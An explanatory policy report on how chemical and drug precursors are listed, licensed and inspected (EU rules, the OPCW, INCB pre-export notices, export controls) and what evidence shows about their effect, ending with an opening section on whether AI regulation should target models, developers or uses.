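The broader methods are attractive mainly because they cover 56 or 73 additional chemicals that traffickers might otherwise try next. Mistakes are also most likely with these chemicals, since officials may have no information about who uses them. According to the annex, covering one family is very low-risk because none of its members has a known lawful use, but covering another group would inevitably include lawful chemicals. The formula could have covered the last six chemicals on the list, but their structures are so different from the rest that including them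 would have made it disproportionately complicated. The Commission treats the methods as complementary, so a regulator could use a formula for most chemicals and name those that don't fit it.

Broader entries take companies longer to check. The annex estimates that a company needs one or two hours to find out whether it handles a newly listed chemical if the entry includes a registry number, and seven to twelve hours if the chemical is identified another way. Under the existing method, if the Commission adds 30 chemicals and 1,200 companies each spend an hour and a half on every one at €35.65 an hour, the total cost is about €1.9 million. A family entry could still save time overall if it replaced a dozen separate listings.

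Several countries already list groups of related chemicals, but they define the groups differently. Canada covers the "derivatives and analogues" of some precursors without limiting which ones. Mexico worked with its chemical industry to name every relative of one precursor individually, to avoid legal loopholes. Canada's approach is harder to evade, but companies or courts may have to work out what counts as an analogue. Mexico's list is clearer but omits any relative its drafters overlooked. The United States names particular families for particular precursors. China, which other countries regard as a source of designer precursors, began listing families in September 2024. When the Commission made its assessment, no country had yet listed drug precursors by formula, although two EU members had used formulas for new recreational drugs.

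The UN took a similar step in March 2024, when the Commission on Narcotic Drugs added 15 close relatives of two controlled precursors to Table I. Nobody had ever detected most of these relatives, so they didn't meet the 1988 convention's requirement for evidence of use in making drugs. Listing them anyway was a considerable change of principle for a regime that had previously waited for traffickers to act, and it depended on a unanimous vote.

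Some evidence suggests that group listing slows evasion. The United States controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class in February 2018, and China did the same in 2019. The impact assessment cites testimony from the US Department of Justice that the American measure significantly slowed the arrival of new variants. However, the department enforces the measure, so it isn't neutral, and its testimony concerns finished drugs, not precursors. The testimony also doesn't establish whether dealers sold less fentanyl or only stopped inventing new kinds.

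### The EU's 2025 proposal

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the EU's two laws on drug precursors. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would create a separate category for designer precursors. Under the preferred option in the impact assessment, these chemicals would be subject to a general ban, with exceptions for lawful uses such as research. A company would notify the authorities if it needed a small quantity and apply for a licence if it needed more. The Commission could list chemicals by family or formula, and in urgent cases a listing could take effect before the two-month objection period ended.

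The Commission also considered a stricter version that would have listed 300 to 400 designer precursors instead of 100 to 200 and required a special licence for any quantity. Traffickers would probably have taken longer to find a way around the longer list. The Commission preferred the shorter one because it would interfere less with research. The shorter list concentrates on relatives of precursors that police have already seized and that are easy to convert. The concern about research has some basis. Of 15 companies that reported side effects from the growth of the illicit trade, six told the Commission's consultants that restricted access to chemicals had made their research harder or more expensive.

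The proposal isn't law yet. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reported on 4 November that two committees of the European Parliament had backed a version of it by 85 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. That version also requires online marketplaces to verify that sellers have authorisation before listings appear. As of 13 November 2026, the Parliament and national governments were negotiating a final text, according to BILL's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, an automated legislative tracker. The tracker also lists a three-year delay between the regulation entering into force and most of it applying, so the new methods may not be in general use before 2030.

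Until then, the EU continues to add chemicals by name. Nine more came under control on 18 September 2026, according to the EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), which had assessed them during 2025. Eight are precursors for synthetic stimulants called cathinones, and the ninth is a precursor for amphetamine. Companies and traffickers both had four months to prepare for the change.

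## How do chemical regimes license buyers and verify producers?

Once a chemical is on a list, the law can place obligations on the factories that make or use it, the firms that ship it abroad, and the shops that sell it. The Chemical Weapons Convention concentrates on factories, international drug control on shipments, and the EU's explosives rules on sales. All three rely mostly on companies to report honestly. This keeps them fairly cheap to run, but someone who never reports anything can escape notice for a long time.

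### Declaring a factory

An ink factory that uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the Schedule 2 precursor, every year has to work out for itself that the Convention applies to it. The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for companies, reduces this to three questions. Does the firm handle a chemical the treaty covers? Does it produce, process, consume, import or export that chemical? Do the quantity and concentration exceed the thresholds in the treaty or in national law? A firm that answers yes to all three reports to its national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW.

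The treaty's thresholds are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. All amounts are per year.

| Chemical | A site must declare | The OPCW can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount made for protection against chemical weapons; over 100 g made for research or medicine | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg |
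| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | Over 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes in total | Over 200 tonnes in total |

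At 12 tonnes, the ink factory must declare its site and accept inspections. At 8 tonnes it would only have to declare the site, and at 900 kg its consumption would appear only in a national total. The last two rows cover plants that handle no listed chemical. According to UK government guidance (2016), these plants are relevant because their equipment is versatile, so a plant that makes one complex chemical today could make another next month.

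Only production counts toward the declaration thresholds for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, so a factory that buys 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to make plastics doesn't have to declare its site. The thresholds spare many small users paperwork and suit a treaty that governments wrote mainly to stop one another from building arsenals. They are much less useful against a small group, which could do great harm with far less than a tonne.

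The ink factory declares its address, the building where it uses the chemical, the amounts it processed or consumed in the past year, and the types of product it made. It must also forecast the next year's activity and report any later addition to the plan at least five days before the work begins. Producers of Schedule 3 chemicals reveal less, because they state their output only in broad ranges such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

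National law can go further than the treaty. Britain has no minimum quantity for reporting Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). In 2025, 253 organisations reported activities below the treaty's thresholds, while British organisations made 76 of the more detailed declarations. The British authority therefore knows about many small users that the treaty would leave out, but it has to handle far more returns.

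The Convention comes close to licensing every user only for Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Britain enforces this limit through its licensing system, which has some exemptions for medical research and safety. In 2025 it licensed 11 organisations, two of which could produce the chemicals. Licensing is practical here because the applicants are few enough for officials to get to know them all.

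### Choosing which sites to inspect

At the end of 2024, 5,072 sites were open to OPCW inspection. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). That is roughly one inspection a year for every 25 sites.

| Type of site | Open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Average gap at that rate |
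|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years |

The ink factory, a Schedule 2 site, can expect an inspection about every five years. On their first visit to a Schedule 2 site, inspectors assess its risk based on the toxicity of the chemicals, the amounts stored and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons. The OPCW uses this assessment to decide how often to return. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, a computer picks sites at random, weighted by geography and what the OPCW knows about each plant. At the 2025 rate, a plant that makes unlisted chemicals has about a 74% chance of going ten years without an inspection.

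The treaty also limits how many inspections a country must accept each year. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, the limit is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 40 sites can therefore receive five inspections, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive only 20, or one for every 50. Coverage is lightest in the countries with the largest chemical industries, which have the most places to hide illicit production.

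Inspections have also become less frequent. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, but 82 in 2020 because of the pandemic. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned in March 2026 that worsening security, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from carrying out the 2026 plan.

### Inside the factory

The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice before inspecting the ink factory, and inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to an extension. At sites for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the notice is 120 hours and the limit is 24 hours. Inspectors at the ink factory have to check that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, that its declared quantities are correct and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to a forbidden use.

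Inspectors can look at the delivery and storage areas, the pipes, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste. They can also see the records they need to rule out diversion, and much of their work is checking these. If the factory received 12 tonnes and its ink production accounts for only 11, they will want to know what happened to the other tonne. The margin of error grows in absolute terms with the size of the plant. A 1% measurement error is 120 kg at the ink factory but 2 tonnes at a plant that handles 200 tonnes.

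Samples could reveal chemicals that the records omit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors "shall" take samples at Schedule 2 sites and "may" take them at the others. The OPCW reported that inspectors took and analysed samples on only six of the 200 inspections in 2024, and on none in 2021 or 2022. The most in any year since 2015 was 11 inspections.

The Convention protects companies' trade secrets during inspections in two ways. A Schedule 2 site normally has a **facility agreement**, which the OPCW and the host government negotiate after the first visit and which sets out how inspections will work. The Convention also allows **managed access**, which lets a site cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and limit an analysis to whether scheduled chemicals are present. Inspectors can then check compliance without learning how the company makes its products.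 However, a site with something to hide can use the same rights, so inspectors have to judge whether a refusal is reasonable.

Before the team leaves, its leader and the national authority sign a preliminary report. The government receives the final report for comment within ten days, and both are confidential, according to India's National Authority. Of the 200 inspections in 2024, 11 raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led to a request for more information in future declarations. Because of mistakes in declarations, three teams went to sites that weren't subject to inspection. None of the inspections left the OPCW uncertain about compliance.

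This record is consistent with both an honest chemical industry and one in which cheats avoid declared sites. Still, inspections make it harder to misuse large, well-equipped factories, where a government could most easily make weapons in quantity.

The OPCW also compares what exporting and importing countries declare. Their declarations for 2023 disagreed on 567 of the 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, or 70%. Many mismatches may be innocent, for example because a shipment left in December and arrived in January, but with so many of them, a real diversion doesn't stand out.

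### Challenge inspections

Syria shows that a government can leave a lot out of its declarations. It joined the Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, but the OPCW could never verify that its declaration was complete. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that over 100 locations might have been involved in the weapons programme. By March 2026 its teams had visited 20 of them. In January 2026 one team went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard for destruction.

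The Convention addresses undeclared sites through the **challenge inspection**, which any member state can demand at any location in another member state. The accused state can't refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so. Governments accepted in 1993 that foreign inspectors might arrive at almost any building in their country at short notice, subject to managed access.

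No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. The Director-General's March 2026 account of the organisation's work doesn't mention one.

Governments have probably avoided making requests for several reasons. A request is a public accusation that can damage relations and invite a counter-accusation. The accuser has to explain its suspicions, which may expose a spy or a method of surveillance. The accused state also gets several days to negotiate access, and if it removes the evidence in that time, the inspectors' report will seem to clear it. Governments have usually preferred gentler methods. Britain invited the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison used in Salisbury, and in 2026 the parties to a dispute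 over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan were holding talks under the Council's supervision. The OPCW's staff can't break such a deadlock, because they have no authority to investigate on their own initiative.

The power to demand access may still deter even if it goes unused. A government planning a secret factory has to consider that a defector or a satellite photograph could lead to such a demand. But the longer nobody makes one, the less reason the government has to worry.

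### Following a drug precursor across a border

The main check in drug-precursor control happens before the chemical leaves the exporting country. Suppose a German company wants to export two tonnes of a Table I precursor to a pharmaceutical firm in Asia. It applies to the German authorities, who send the importing government a **pre-export notification** with details of the shipment. The 1988 drug convention entitles governments to this notice if they ask for it. Since 2006, governments have exchanged most of these notices through PEN Online, a system run by the INCB.

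The importing government can then check whether the buyer exists, has a licence and plausibly needs two tonnes. For some stimulant precursors, the INCB publishes estimates of how much each country legitimately needs in a year, so an order for three times that amount should attract attention. If the importing government objects, the exporting government can stop the shipment. Under EU law, if the importing government doesn't reply within 15 working days, the exporting country may let the shipment go.

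The INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) reports that 170 countries and territories have registered users and send 30,000 to 35,000 notices a year. In 2025 the system helped to stop the diversion of 3 tonnes of a precursor, enough for an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl. That is a large benefit for some paperwork and a few weeks' delay. But importing governments have never opened about 75,000 (15%) of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, and opening a notice doesn't mean that anyone contacted the buyer.

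PEN Online works well for chemicals that traffickers divert from lawful trade, because both governments can compare the order with the buyer's business. It can't detect smuggled or deliberately mislabelled shipments. It also covers only listed chemicals, and the INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment* (2025) found that fewer than 15% of the 147 chemicals in recently reported trafficking incidents were under international control. In 2022 the INCB added PEN Online Light, which lets governments voluntarily notify each other about unlisted chemicals. It tracked more than 136,000 tonnes of them in 2024, over four times the main system's tonnage, although the main system also handled far more chemicals measured in litres.

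Some countries also check the end user in domestic sales. In the EU, a buyer of a Category 1 or Category 2 drug precursor normally has to sign a declaration saying what the chemical is for, and only licence holders can buy those in Category 1. The seller may not spot a false declaration, but the police then have a document with a name on it.

### Buying a restricted chemical in a shop

The EU's explosives rules apply the same idea to ordinary customers. A member of the public who wants 20% hydrogen peroxide for a hobby, for example, needs a licence. Some member states issue none, so hobbyists there can't buy it. Elsewhere, officials consider why the applicant needs it, whether something weaker would do, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. A licence lasts for up to three years. The shop must check the licence against the buyer's identity document and record the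 sale on the licence.

A hairdresser or a cleaning company doesn't need a licence but has to prove that it is a real business. The seller asks for identification, the company's name, address and tax or registration number, and the intended use. After one check, the seller can skip it for similar orders during the following year. The seller must keep the information for 18 months so that the police can inspect it.

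Sellers must also watch for suspicious transactions, including sales of reportable chemicals such as acetone. The regulation gives examples of warning signs, such as a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for or refuses to show identification. The seller may refuse the sale and must report the attempt to a national contact point within 24 hours. Businesses must also report any significant loss or theft within 24 hours of discovering it. Online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions too, although they usually don't see the customer.

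Each check takes a shop only a few minutes, but the regulation applies to a very large number of shops, and a large chain has to train every cashier. The burden on hobbyists is greater, because they spend time on the process, pay fees and may have to give up their hobby. The weak point is the cashier's judgement. A malicious buyer with a calm manner and a plausible story looks like any other customer, and a cashier who sells thousands of products may not know which of them are precursors.

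### Exports of goods that are on no list

The **Australia Group** is an informal arrangement through which 42 countries and the EU coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq had used imported precursors to make chemical weapons during its war with Iran. Members agree on common lists, and each requires its exporters to get a licence for anything on them. The lists cover more precursors than the Convention's schedules, and they also cover equipment such as reactors, pumps and valves that resist corrosive chemicals.

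Before granting a licence, officials look at the buyer, the stated use and the risk that someone will pass the goods on. When one member of the group refuses an export, it tells the others, which have agreed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This is meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from getting the goods from another. It doesn't cover suppliers in non-member countries, including China and Russia, and members have no legal obligation to one another to follow the group's rules.

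Members also have **catch-all controls**, which apply to unlisted goods. If the government tells an exporter that an order may be meant for a chemical or biological weapons programme, the exporter needs a licence, even for an ordinary pump. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must report it to the government, which decides whether to require a licence. Like the general purpose criterion, these controls depend on what the goods are for, so they work only when an intelligence agency or the exporter already suspects a weapons purpose.

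Export controls burden honest exporters with paperwork, delays and lost orders. Catch-all controls add uncertainty because firms cannot look up in advance whether they will apply. A large company can employ specialists to investigate its customers, but a small one may stop selling to countries that look risky.

### Guarding chemicals against theft

All these checks cover only chemicals that leave the site through a sale. The United States used to address theft and sabotage through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007. Any facility that held more than a set amount of any of roughly 300 chemicals had to complete an online survey. The Department of Homeland Security used the answers to identify high-risk facilities, which had to write security plans and accept inspections. There were about 3,200 of these facilities by 2023.

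The programme set standards for results, such as detecting intruders or vetting staff, and let each facility choose how to meet them. That was cheaper than requiring the same security measures everywhere, but guards, cameras and background checks could still be expensive for a small warehouse. The law also exempted several kinds of site, including public waterworks, many of which store chlorine.

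CFATS depended on a law that Congress had to renew periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to a quick vote and the programme lapsed on 28 July. The department could no longer inspect facilities, enforce their security plans or require them to report their chemicals, and facilities could no longer use its database to check staff for links to terrorism. Congress still hadn't renewed the programme two years later. Companies could choose to keep their security measures and ask the government for free advice.

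## Do precursor controls prevent harm?

Almost all the statistical evidence on precursor controls comes from studies of illegal drugs, which harm enough people for researchers to see changes month to month. Attacks with chemical weapons or home-made explosives are too rare to measure this way. The drug studies suggest that depriving large producers of a critical chemical can cut supply sharply, usually for a few months to a few years.

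### Did a supply shock reduce fentanyl deaths?

In the United States, deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold over 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) argues that a major disruption of the illegal trade, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", reduced deaths in both the United States and Canada.

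Part of their evidence is a fall in purity, since dealers who run short of a drug often dilute it instead of raising the price. *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the powder American authorities seized averaged about 25% fentanyl at its peak in early 2023 and about 11% by the end of 2024. The number of fentanyl seizures also fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Less police effort could explain the drop in seizures, but the authors think this unlikely because fentanyl was such a prominent political issue.

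Users also complained of shortages. Vangelov and Reuter, in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, searched a Reddit forum on fentanyl for the word "drought". It appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads (0.1%) from January 2020 to June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 (3.6%) from July 2023 to October 2024. People who post on Reddit aren't representative of fentanyl users, but a 27-fold increase is hard to dismiss.

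Canadian data help locate the disruption. Mexican cartels make the fentanyl sold in the United States, while Canadian groups mostly make their own, and both rely on precursors from China. A war between cartels or a crackdown at the Mexican border should have had little effect on Canada. Yet Canadian deaths from opioid poisoning began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, as did hospital admissions and ambulance calls. The researchers therefore suspect the cause lay in China.

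China did act against sellers of precursors. Its embassy in Washington said that the government shut down 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests*. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of foreign customers. However, American deaths began to fall in mid-2023, months before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate that November. Humphreys suggests that China may have started its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown, a drug policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, is sceptical, because relations were tense and Beijing would have wanted credit.

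China's formal listings came later still, with three fentanyl precursors controlled in September 2024 and two more in July 2025 (Liu 2026, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*). These listings came more than a year after the decline began, so if Chinese action did start the decline, it must have worked through pressure on sellers.

In the most detailed rebuttal, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested the purity argument region by region. If purer fentanyl kills more people, deaths should have risen while purity was rising, but in most of the country they fell.

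| Region | Change in death rate while purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change in death rate while purity more than halved (October 2023 to September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Dasgupta and colleagues also compared deaths with inflation and consumer sentiment, which have no pharmacological connection with overdoses. The correlations were 0.63 and −0.73, both stronger than the 0.37 that the original study reported for purity. Many things rose and fell around the pandemic, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence that one caused the other. A change in sampling may also explain some of the rise and fall in measured purity, because in 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated on seizures of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer.

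These objections weaken the purity figures more than the case for a shortage. Each regional test covers only 12 or 15 months, and the Reddit posts don't depend on what the DEA chose to test. Fentanyl concentrations in urine also fell among people entering methadone treatment, according to *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*. Fentanyl probably did become weaker or scarcer in many places.

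It is much less clear how many lives that saved, because over the same period more people had naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, treatment was easier to get, and fewer people were starting to use opioids. According to the Cato Institute, the researchers Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal argue that a fall was likely anyway, because the pandemic had pushed deaths above their long-term trend, partly by killing the most vulnerable users sooner. Liu reasonably concludes that Chinese controls may have contributed, but that the evidence doesn't establish how much.

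The decline has also lasted longer than one might expect from a precursor shortage. Synthetic opioids killed about 38,000 people in 2025, according to provisional figures, roughly half the number in 2023. The Partnership to End Addiction points out that the researchers can't explain why traffickers haven't found new ingredients or turned to suppliers in countries such as India. Methamphetamine producers adapted much faster.

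### How methamphetamine producers adapted

In mid-1995 the US government shut down a company that was diverting methamphetamine precursors to illegal producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and hospital admissions returned to near their old levels within 18 months. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

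The total effect of the 50% fall in admissions was smaller than that figure suggests. If admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the total reduction would equal about four and a half months of normal admissions. Reuter and Caulkins (2003) raise this point in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* about an earlier study by Cunningham and Liu, which measured the peak effect but not the total effect over time.

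Cunningham and Liu examined hospital admissions in three western states after four federal rules on precursors. Admissions fell by 35% in California after the 1989 rule and by 48% to 71% across the three states after the August 1995 rule. The 1996 rule had no effect, perhaps because it covered products that large producers seldom used, but admissions fell sharply again after the 1997 rule. These declines almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months.

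Reuter and Caulkins checked these results against other data and found mixed support. Emergency department visits for other drugs also fell by 25% after the 1989 rule, so precursor control was probably not the only cause. An official price series showed no increase in 1995, although Dobkin and Nicosia later found that prices tripled that year. The share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine did fall, from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. The 1995 rule took effect within months of the company's closure, so the two studies partly measure the same shock and shouldn't count as two independent successes.

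Producers recovered by changing their inputs. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) recount in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that the first federal law covered the main precursors as bulk powder but not in processed forms. Later laws covered more products, and each time producers switched to products that were still exempt, until many were using ordinary cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines, and most made buyers show identification.

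The state laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. This was a benefit in itself, because the laboratories are dangerous and produce toxic waste. But Dobkin and colleagues found no change in the drug's price or in how many people tested positive for it, probably because Mexican producers replaced the lost supply. Mexico tightened its controls and banned the precursors in 2008, but the American price fell from $152 per pure gram in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%, according to *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. A witness told the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) that almost all methamphetamine on the American market was now pure.

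Precursor controls have a better record across the wider literature. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions against methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin, and judged 14 of the interventions effective.

| Target of the intervention | Number | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
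| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| A company diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

In the table, upstream controls did better than retail controls. The numbers understate the difference, because several of the retail successes reduced the number of small laboratories without making the drug scarcer. Interventions failed when they covered chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers, or left another source open. In the Czech Republic, for example, stricter rules on medicines led traffickers to turn to neighbouring countries for supplies.

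Cocaine and heroin producers seem to find substitutes less easily. In 2006, the United States regulated a chemical used to make cocaine. The price of cocaine then doubled, and the share of Americans who reported using it in the past year fell by 32%. These effects had barely faded seven years later. The reviewers want other researchers to check the result in other countries, because all cocaine comes from South America and a real shortage should appear everywhere it is sold.

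The review has large gaps. None of the included studies covers fentanyl, and the most recent intervention dates from 2010, before designer precursors became common. Almost all the studies look for a break in a trend when a rule took effect, and in seven of them the reviewers saw a high risk that other events had influenced the result. The studies also don't establish which part of a rule produced any effect, or how much that effect depended on enforcement.

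### What Aum Shinrikyo and Syria bought

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands. The group had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production building, and it bought chemicals and equipment openly through companies it had set up. Most of these goods had ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention wasn't yet in force, and Japan had no specific law against making sarin until after the subway attack.

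The police did have clues. People living near the group's compound complained of fumes in July 1994, and by the end of that year investigators had found traces of sarin production in the soil there. Stronger laws might have let them act sooner. A supplier's report about an unknown company placing large orders might also have led them to the compound before the first attack, but only if someone had found the orders odd.

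Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the group, concluded that terrorists can make chemical weapons more easily than biological ones. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his reasoning that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, while a trained chemist finds the work of making chemical weapons familiar. If expertise is a weaker barrier for chemical weapons, controls on materials matter more.

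Syria was a much harder case, because the buyer was a government. In 2014 the British government told Parliament that British companies had sold Syria hundreds of tonnes of chemicals between 1983 and 1986, and that Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents. The companies hadn't needed export licences at the time. Many governments introduced such licences soon afterwards, but Syria still built up the stockpile it surrendered after joining the Convention in 2013.

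Even then, controls failed to stop some exports. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of exporting chemicals to Syria without the required licences between 2014 and 2016. One of the chemicals was a common solvent that is also a nerve agent precursor. The case doesn't establish that Syria made a weapon from the solvent, but international investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

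Mostly, though, Syrian forces used chlorine, which is not on any schedule. Chlorine is much less deadly than sarin. The chlorine attack on Douma killed 43 people, whereas a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013 killed hundreds, or over 1,400 by the US government's estimate. Syria's loss of most of its nerve agents therefore probably made each attack less lethal. But the Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war by early 2019, about 90% of them after Ghouta. Checks on buyers could not have prevented this, because a government that runs waterworks has a lawful reason to hold chlorine.

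### The EU's explosives rules

The EU's first regulation on explosives precursors applied from September 2014. The European Commission has since named five attacks from 2015 to 2019 in which terrorists used home-made explosives, including those in Paris, Brussels and Manchester. All five took place under the first regulation, so it didn't stop every bomber. It may still have prevented other attacks, but nobody knows how many people gave up or got caught while looking for materials.

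Official evaluations have mostly measured activity. In 2017 the Commission credited the regulation with reducing the amount of precursors on the market and increasing reports of suspicious transactions. These results suggest that shops changed what they did, but they don't measure how many attacks were prevented. The EU still decided that the rules were too weak and replaced them. The new regulation, which has applied since February 2021, restricted two more chemicals and required criminal background checks for licences. EUbusiness reports that the Commission also set up a programme to monitor the new regulation's results and impact. A formal evaluation was due by 2 February 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019).

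Retail checks may be more useful against bombers than the American experience with cold medicines suggests. Checks on cold medicine sales closed small laboratories, but the drug market survived because large foreign producers took over. Bombers are also small producers, but they usually have no foreign supplier of finished bombs.

### Measuring attacks that did not happen

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several prominent Americans predicted after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No terrorist chemical attack since has injured nearly as many people as Aum's attack in Tokyo. Precursor controls may partly explain this, but so may better intelligence work, the technical difficulty of such attacks, and the fact that guns and ordinary bombs are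 easier to use.

Chemical attacks are too rare for statistics to separate these explanations. Suppose a country would suffer one attack every ten years on average, and a new control halves that rate. The chance of a decade with no attacks rises from 37% to 61%, so a quiet decade would be unsurprising whether or not the control worked. Researchers would need about 450 years of records before the control and another 450 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. Fentanyl deaths are common enough that a halving of the rate shows up within months.

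Regulators therefore have to judge weapons controls by indirect evidence, such as whether test buyers get past a shop's checks, how many suspicious orders lead to an investigation, and what failed plotters tell police about why they failed. They can use this evidence to identify weak controls, but not to calculate how many lives a control has saved.

The drug studies are also a poor guide to the value of a temporary effect. In a drug market, demand persists through a shortage, and many producers stand to profit by ending it. A year's delay still saves lives if the drug is as deadly as fentanyl, but the harm resumes once one producer finds a new precursor and others copy the method.

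A delayed plot may never resume, because the people involved can run out of money, quarrel or lose their nerve, and the police have longer to find them. Suppose that 30% of delayed plots end each year for these reasons. A control that delays every plot by two years would then prevent about half of them, since only 49% (0.7 × 0.7) would remain. Even a delay of a few days can matter. Japanese police raided Aum Shinrikyo's compound on 22 March 1995, two days after the subway attack, which the group had apparently carried out to disrupt the investigation.

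Delay achieves less against a government like Syria's, which had decades to build its arsenal and no police to fear. It also achieves much less if nobody is looking for the plotters in the meantime. A shop that refuses a suspicious buyer without reporting the attempt may delay that buyer by only a week, while a report gives the police a lead.

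## Should law act on AI models, their developers or their uses?

Chemical controls can delay attackers because attackers need the chemical. A rule for AI models would delay them only if the models gave them something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and people who disagree about how to regulate AI often disagree about whether they do. They also tend to worry about different harms. People who fear an engineered pandemic usually want rules for models or their developers, while people who fear biased hiring software usually want rules for the employers who use it. Both groups may be right about their own problem, because fines deter employers but mostly don't deter terrorists.

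### Regulating models

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, made an influential early case for regulating models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that because the most advanced models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, far more people could misuse a model than could make one. A regulator therefore has far fewer makers than users to watch.

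A safeguard in the model also protects everything built on it. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help with dangerous pathogens, the model will refuse in the developer's chatbot, in a hospital's software and in a student's app, at least while the developer runs it on its own servers. A regulator that controlled uses instead would have to deal with each product separately.

The last premise is that penalties for misuse, like liability, won't deter a mass attacker. Anderljung and colleagues add that sector-specific rules mostly bind easily identified companies, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and that criminals and terrorists are much harder to regulate.

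They also argue for testing models before release because new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. Some abilities are discovered only later, as when users found that asking a model to reason step by step could improve its answers. The paper therefore recommends duties throughout a model's life, including a risk assessment and scrutiny by outside experts before release, and monitoring afterwards.

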